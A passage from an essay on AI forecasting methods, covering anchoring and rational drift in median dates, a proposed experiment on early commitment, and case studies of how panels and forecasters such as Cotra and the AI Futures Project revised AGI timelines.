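*M* should be zero. If it is 0.1, a forecast that starts at 80% rises by 6 points more, on average, than one that starts at 20%, which means the model tends to become surer of what it already thought. He and colleagues had a second model rate how confident each answer was at the start and end of its reasoning. *M* was usually positive on forecasting questions, and models with higher values had worse Brier scores. The method would also work on human panels, but random variation would lower *M*, because people whose first answer was too high by chance tend to give a lower one next time.

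### Dates that drift for good reasons

Lock-in can make a forecast keep moving in the same direction, but so can rational updating, as Gregory Lewis explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. The average of the possible future forecasts has to equal today's forecast, but the most likely change can still be in a known direction. In his example, a forecaster in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Because Macron is the favourite, most news will probably be good for him and might raise the forecast to 63%, while a surprise would lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%, but an observer will see the forecast go up two times out of three.

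The effect is stronger for questions of the form "Will this happen by 2036?" when the event could happen at any time. If it has a 5% chance each year, a ten-year forecast falls from 40.1% to 37.0% after a year without the event. The 5% chance that the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100% exactly balances this decline. An organiser who tests only open questions leaves out all the jumps and will conclude that forecasters were too slow to lower their estimates. Most long-range AI questions are still open, so this error is easy to make. Both tests should include every question the panel started with.

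The same example is more confusing as a date. With a 5% chance each year, the chance that the event still hasn't happened after *t* years is 0.95ᵗ, which reaches 50% when *t* is:

ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5

The median year is therefore always about 13.5 years away. A forecaster who says mid-2040 at the end of 2026 should say mid-2041 a year later if nothing has happened, and mid-2042 the year after. Their view of the technology hasn't changed, and the only new evidence is that time has passed.

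A forecaster who says mid-2040 every year has changed their mind a lot. By the end of 2031, their median is 8.5 years away, which implies a yearly chance of about 7.8% instead of 5%. If a panel's median year stays the same for five years, readers may think the panel hasn't changed its view when it has moved towards expecting the event sooner.

Few people think the chance of a major AI milestone is the same every year, but an organiser can work out the expected drift from any first forecast that gives probabilities for several dates. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gave a 10% chance by the end of 2030, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2044. If the milestone hasn't happened by the end of 2030, 90% of the original probability remains, and the new median is the date by which the original forecast gave 10% plus half of 90%, or 55%. That is about 2042. A forecaster who still says 2040 at the end of 2030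 has in effect moved their forecast two years earlier, and one who says 2045 has moved it three years later. The organiser should run Nordhaus's test on these differences, not on the raw dates.

Even after this adjustment, median years are hard to use because the rule about averages doesn't apply to medians. In the 5% example, the average date is 20 years away. It has a 95% chance of moving one year later and a 5% chance of moving 19 years earlier, so its expected change is zero. The median also has a 95% chance of moving one year later, but it moves only about 13 years earlier if the event happens, so on average it moves about 0.3 years later each year.

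Augenblick and Rabin also show that no sequence of expected values is suspicious by itself, because someone who thinks the outcome could be enormous can reasonably make enormous revisions. To judge the size of a change in date, an organiser needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was. On average, the squared change should equal the fall in variance, where variance is the square of the typical error. If panelists put their typical error at 10 years in one round and 8 years in the next, the average squared change should be 100 − 64 = 36, a typical change of 6 years. If most of them moved by a year, they either moved too little or became too confident. The test uses the average date, which doesn't exist for someone who thinks the event may never happen. For such people, the chance that the event happens by a fixed year is easier to test.

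Lewis also suggests using calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, to check for sluggish revision. If a panel's first forecasts are well calibrated, but events it later rates at 80% happen 90% of the time, the panel has been too slow to raise its forecasts. This check requires many resolved questions.

### An experiment on early commitment

None of these tests can show that writing down a first estimate caused a forecaster to move too little, because a forecaster who wrote nothing down might have moved just as little. To find out, an organiser would have to randomly assign some forecasters to write down an early estimate and others not to.

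Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, came closest. Some participants wrote down an initial estimate before getting more information, and their final answers were substantially less accurate than those of participants who hadn't. Falk and Zimmermann thought the best explanation was that people want to be consistent with themselves. This is stronger evidence than the calorie experiments, which found no effect of writing a number down but compared different groups of students.

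Evidence from political science suggests a smaller effect. Many researchers who study how messages change opinions avoid asking for people's opinions beforehand, in case they stick to their first answer. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared asking first with not asking first in six studies and found that asking first caused little or no bias. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) repeated part of this work with 13,163 American adults and found that asking first slightly reduced the messages' effects. But an opinion about a policy has no right answer, so these studies can't show whether asking first made anyone less accurate.

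An AI panel could test the effect of early commitment on its own questions. The organiser would choose questions resolving within about three months, such as the best score on a benchmark or the longest time horizon METR has measured by then. Every panelist sees all the questions, reads the same briefing and gives final estimates. For a random half of the questions, different for each person, the panelist also writes a first estimate before reading. For the other half, they spend the same time on another relevant task, such as rereading the question's definitions. Comparing each person's two halves removes differences in skill between people. Guessing the answer to one question had almost no effect on what people learned about others, so the two halves shouldn't interfere much.

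The main result is the size of the final errors, measured in standard deviations so that questions are comparable. If errors are larger on the questions with first estimates, early commitment has done harm. To check whether anchoring is the reason, the organiser can see if the final answers on those questions lie between the first estimates and the answers of people who made none. For example, if first estimates of a benchmark score average 48%, final ones average 56%, and people who made no first estimate average 60%, then *a* is 8/12, or about 0.67. This pull towards the first estimate isn't necessarily harmful, because the briefing may have been too optimistic. If the actual score is 54%, the people who started at 48% were more accurate.

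If errors are smaller on the questions with first estimates, Saffo's side has the better case. A short quiz on the briefing would show whether panelists learned more from it after making a first estimate. If they learned more but forecast worse, the organiser could ask for guesses about present facts but not about the future. Saffo also wanted people to try to disprove their first estimate, so a separate group could write down what would prove theirs wrong before reading the briefing.

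To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, the experiment needs about 31/*d*² final estimates, where *d* is the smallest difference worth finding. That is roughly 125 estimates for a difference of 0.5, 350 for 0.3 and 785 for 0.2. Forty people answering 20 questions each would give 800.

This assumes that early commitment has the same effect on every question, which is unlikely because it should help when the briefing is misleading and hurt when the briefing is good. If the effect varies between questions by about 0.3 standard deviations, 800 estimates on 20 questions give only about a 50% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2. Having 40 people answer 40 questions would bring that chance back to about 80%. A surprising model release could also affect most of the questions at once, so the organiser should spread the questions over several quarters,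 with a new briefing each quarter.

Few AI panels are this large, but several could run the same design and combine their results. Organisers could also run it on language models, which can answer thousands of times. They would need to score accuracy as well as behaviour, since a change in behaviour may not improve accuracy. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, AI agents chose chemistry and biology experiments. When researchers removed the record of earlier results from the agents' prompts, the agents explored options further from what they had already tried, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the agents did better or worse overall.

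## How AI forecasts have moved when people revised them

Survey organisers have rarely asked the same people the same question about AI twice. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in spring 2026, when it repeated a question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first survey, nine months earlier, about how much AI will have changed society by 2040.

### One question, nine months apart

The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Panelists gave a probability for each level. A person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities.

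| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The comparison covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. A change of 0.20 is equivalent to a panelist moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The share of these experts who gave "technology of the century" their highest probability rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026. The superforecasters' most common choice went from "decade" to "century".

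The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast. This is weak evidence of lock-in because one point is a wide band. It would include someone who was certain of level 7 (credit cards) in 2025 and certain of level 8 (electricity) in 2026. Another 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. Individuals therefore moved a lot more than the averages suggest, though some of that movement is probably random variation in how a person answers from one time to the next.

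Panelists whose first answers were sound had no reason to change them, so even if nobody had revised, that would not have proved lock-in. Each person's short-range forecasts would help to show whose answers were sound. If the people whose short-range forecasts fell furthest below the actual results kept their 2040 answers unchanged, that would be much better evidence of lock-in than the 74%.

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half of the gap between the groups. They may have had more to correct, since Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than experts did. But the first-round results had been public for months by then, so some superforecasters may have been moving towards the experts' forecasts.

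### Forecasts that events overtook

The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 are easier to judge. The public's median forecast for the time horizon at 80% success was 3 hours, slightly below the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR reported a time horizon of just over 3 hours. By then, 1.05 of the 1.18 doublings that the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened.

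Later progress is harder to measure because the best systems were outgrowing METR's tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it describes. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. The original plot showed a doubling every four months. If the 80% horizon has kept that pace since May, it will be about 12 hours at the end of December, more than three times the median expert's forecast.

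METR's individual time horizon measurements are less certain than their growth trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such an error would shift the April and May measurements together, so the panel's forecast of growth would still look too low.

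None of this is lock-in, because the panelists had answered the question only once. Their next answers will be a good test for it. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030. If the horizon doubled every four months from METR's May reading, it would have reached eight hours in late October 2026, so a panelist who answers 2030 again should have to explain why.

The panel's 2025 forecasts about mathematics became outdated even faster. The organisers asked how likely it was that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. The median expert said 60%, the most optimistic quarter said at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter said 30% or less. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, followed in November 2026.

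A forecast for 2040 can be reasonable even if the event comes early, so it makes sense to judge each view by the probability it gave to the event happening this soon. If the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies about 7% by November 2026, 81% implies about 13%, and 30% implies about 3%. A proof this early was unlikely on all three views, but over four times as likely on the optimistic view (81%) as on the pessimistic one (30%). Anyone who had trusted those two equally should now give the optimist about four-fifths of the weight, and a panelist who said 30% has a strong reason to reconsider their other long-range forecasts too.

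Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were similarly surprised. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to the organisers' 2025 report on the tournament's accuracy. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Participants had made their final forecasts in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the error shows how far off an unrevised estimate can be after nearly three years, but not whether the same people would have revised it enough.

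### When the starting figure is out of date

Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 also covers a single round, but the survey gave participants a possible anchor. It listed a current value for each quantity and asked what the value would be at the end of 2025. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

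| Quantity | Value when forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 41% |
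| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, but the revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Epoch AI suggests that some people may have anchored on an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' true total was about $6.4 billion.

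The stale figure explains only part of the error. The median forecast was 3.4 times the printed value. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which would have removed about $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest came from expecting revenue to double or triple in a year when it grew nearly fivefold. An organiser who updates every baseline on the day the survey opens will fix only the error from the stale figure.

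An outdated figure may have made some forecasts for SWE-bench Verified more accurate. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the record to 72%, but the organisers updated the survey only some weeks after it opened, and some participants reasoned from the old figure of 55%. That probably lowered their forecasts, and the median forecast was still too high.

### Surveys with new respondents

In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. The 2022 survey moved it one year earlier, to 2060. The 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, moved it another thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

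Most respondents had no earlier answer of their own to anchor on, though the results look as if a group kept its first estimate and then changed it abruptly. Of the 740 people who answered in 2022, only 45 had also answered in 2016, and the 2023 group was mostly new as well.

Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts for 32 specific milestones. A few of them moved enormously.

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | Median date in 2022 |
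|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 |
| Write code for a simple sorting algorithm | 2026 | 2025 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 |

Even the largest revision in the list, 29 years in the first row, was too small. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is far harder than a typical theorem in a top journal, came 11 years before the revised date.

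The typical milestone moved the other way, with its date slipping three years between two surveys held six years apart. Alexander places this between two extremes. If people named the same year whenever they were asked, the date wouldn't slip at all, and if they always named the same distance into the future, it would slip by six years. The second pattern is reasonable if the milestone has the same chance of being reached each year. By that standard, the 2022 respondents had moved somewhat towards expecting things sooner.

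Researchers' AI forecasts hadn't moved nearly enough by 2022. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached by the time of his article. All nine came earlier than the 2022 medians, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the 2022 median was 2027. ChatGPT achieved five more milestones within three months of the survey, though the median forecasts for those had been four to ten years.

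Alexander's explanation resembles Platt's law, but with a different standard number of years for each level of difficulty. In both surveys, respondents put easy-sounding milestones about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about fifty. The wording may have encouraged this, since organisers repeated the same questions with the same fixed periods in each round. A series of surveys can therefore show the pattern that lock-in would produce even though hardly anyone answered twice.

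### Ajeya Cotra's dates

Forecasters who revise in public under their own names leave a better record. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system with human-level abilities and when companies could afford it, and put AGI around the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own date to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the original error in Cotra's report to its estimate of how fast effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows. Cotra's report and a later version by Tom Davidson had it growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but data from 2020 to 2025 put the factor at 10.7. The report's "biological anchors", which are reference points for computing power such as the amount the human brain uses, held up fairly well.

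The size of that error is easy to see in a stripped-down version of the calculation:

years needed = log(shortfall) / log(yearly growth)

If AGI takes a trillion times more effective computing power than the largest systems of 2020 used, growth of 3.6 times a year reaches that level in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year reaches it in about 12. When John Crox put newer numbers into Davidson's version, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

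The faulty input was algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a paper that found that the computing power needed for one image recognition task had halved every 16 months. She used this and similar results as "anchoring points", then assumed slower progress because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow task with a clear score. She estimated progress of about 30% a year, or a halving every 32 months. The later data imply a halving roughly every 8 months.

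Cotra had sensible reasons for moving a long way from her starting estimate of 16 months, but she moved in the wrong direction. Her forecast would have been better if she had kept the original estimate. Her mistake was different from insufficient adjustment, so advice to move further from anchors would not have helped her.

If we take 2053 as the starting date and 2030 as the date the evidence supports, her revision to 2040 covered 13 of the 23 years, an *a* of about 0.57. But the 2030 figure rests on data up to 2025, which nobody had in 2022. Judged by what she could have known then, her revision may well have been big enough, with an *a* close to 1.

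Cotra's more recent forecasts show no sign of being locked to her first estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting on 14 January that the time horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by December, and she had gone slightly higher because recent progress looked faster. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. By 5 March she expected more than 100 hours.

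She revised her forecast after a model was estimated to have a horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate alone is weak evidence, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she said she didn't take the number literally. She gave more weight to the fact that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and to reports of AI agents completing projects that would take a person weeks. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months, somewhat faster than the recent trend. She may have overshot, but she clearly moved away from her earlier estimate of 24 hours.

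### The AI Futures Project's dates

The longest such record comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists median years for AGI from two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, often with the reason for a change. The table gives the most recent figure each had stated at the time.

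| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| Late 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The older entries are rough. Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's 2070 date from a 30% forecast for 2040, and the 2030 date from late 2020 is for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

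Lifland moved his forecast earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031 (one step, to 2035 in mid-2024, isn't in the table). On Nordhaus's test, a run of revisions in the same direction suggests that each one was too small, although one person's forecasts are far too few to settle it. New evidence did arrive during those years. In 2022 he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and in late 2024 scores on RE-Bench were higher than he would have guessed.

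For two of the other revisions, Lifland says he has forgotten exactly why he moved. One came partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. In 2021 he had discounted such people's views because people who expect AGI early tend to be the ones who go into AI safety. A note written when he made the revision would have shown whether he dropped that argument for a reason or had just heard the other side more often.

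Kokotajlo's median forecast stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. This could be lock-in, but medians tend to drift later as time passes without the event, so a fixed median usually means the forecaster has come to expect the event a little sooner. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between benchmark results and real work.

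During 2025 both forecasters moved their estimates later. Newspapers reported the change as a retreat, and several got its size wrong by comparing a most likely year with a median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario depicted what its authors thought most likely, and that 2027 was close to their most likely year. His median when the scenario came out was already 2031, so his move to 2035 was a shift of four years. Comparing 2035 with the scenario's 2027 makes it look like eight.

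The forecasts reversed direction in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further move. It also changed what the dates meant by assuming from then on that development would go as fast as is technically feasible, so some of the difference between January and August may come from the new definition.

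The largest jump came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a system able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving by the start of 2029. For AI that can automate all white-collar work, the group's estimates of the chance of arrival before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

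Kokotajlo's dates moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and back to around 2028 in about 19 months, so he was clearly not locked in to his first estimate. A critic could call this overreaction, since someone who never revised would have ended up in the same place. However, the evidence did reverse. Even the project's most aggressive model run in August had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one METR's report implied, and something that unlikely should move a forecast a long way.

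### Anchors inside a model

The project's members usually revise their forecast by changing the inputs to a model, running it again and then adjusting the output by hand. The previous date isn't part of the calculation, which removes the most obvious anchor, but the inputs are estimates too, and their previous values could also act as anchors.

The April update is a good example. Its main target was the date when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo changed his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon that such a system would need from three years of work to one. A simple extrapolation shows what each change does, if the horizon starts at 1.5 hours in April 2026 and a year of work is 2,000 hours:

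| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.0 | October 2031 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.0 | April 2030 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 10.4 | October 2029 |

The first change accounts for 18 months and the second for 6. The project's full model gives earlier dates because it also allows AI to speed up AI research. Its forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

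Forecasters can more easily anchor on the horizon needed than on the doubling time. Anyone can check a doubling time against new measurements, and the project revised its figure partly because new AI models kept to the faster trend. The horizon needed is a judgement that no measurement settles, and Kokotajlo cut it by two-thirds because one new AI model impressed him. If he had kept it at three years out of habit, the forecast date would have been six months later and the forecasting model would have looked just as objective. An organiser given a model-based forecast should therefore ask for the old and new value of every input, and the reason for each change.

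People can also choose inputs that lead back to the date they already believe. The August update admits that this might have happened unconsciously. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their parameters, although Lifland had seen results from a simplified version of the model before setting some of his. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date, one based on time horizons, one on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on company revenue. He took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three people had each set the inputs for one method without seeing the others' answers.

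A model's structure can limit how far a forecast moves even when every input is current. When METR's report came out in November, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the reported acceleration. This is a sound way to use evidence, and it gave February 2027 as the date when AI would replace human researchers. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But even in the most aggressive set of simulations, fewer than 4% had reached the reported acceleration, so the new date depends on unusual runs of a model that had just failed. The group looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

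An old belief can most easily return when a forecaster adjusts a model's output by hand. In April 2025, two versions of the project's model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman programmer, while Lifland's own median was 2030. He had allowed for mistakes in the model and for other methods that pointed to later dates. An outsider can't distinguish this from reluctance to give up a later date. But the project found errors in the model within months, which supports his adjustment, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's answer.

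The scenario itself has become a starting point too. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), its authors compared its numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They could then stretch the rest of the scenario to fit:

new date = April 2025 + (date in the scenario − April 2025) / pace

The scenario's final burst of progress, which takes up all of 2027, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, more data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%, which moves the burst to between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

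This is close to what Saffo recommended. The authors committed early to a scenario detailed enough to be wrong, and checking it gave them a forecast they could compare with the model's. However, the method can correct only the scenario's speed, not mistakes about which events happen. For example, the scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the authors say does not seem to have happened.
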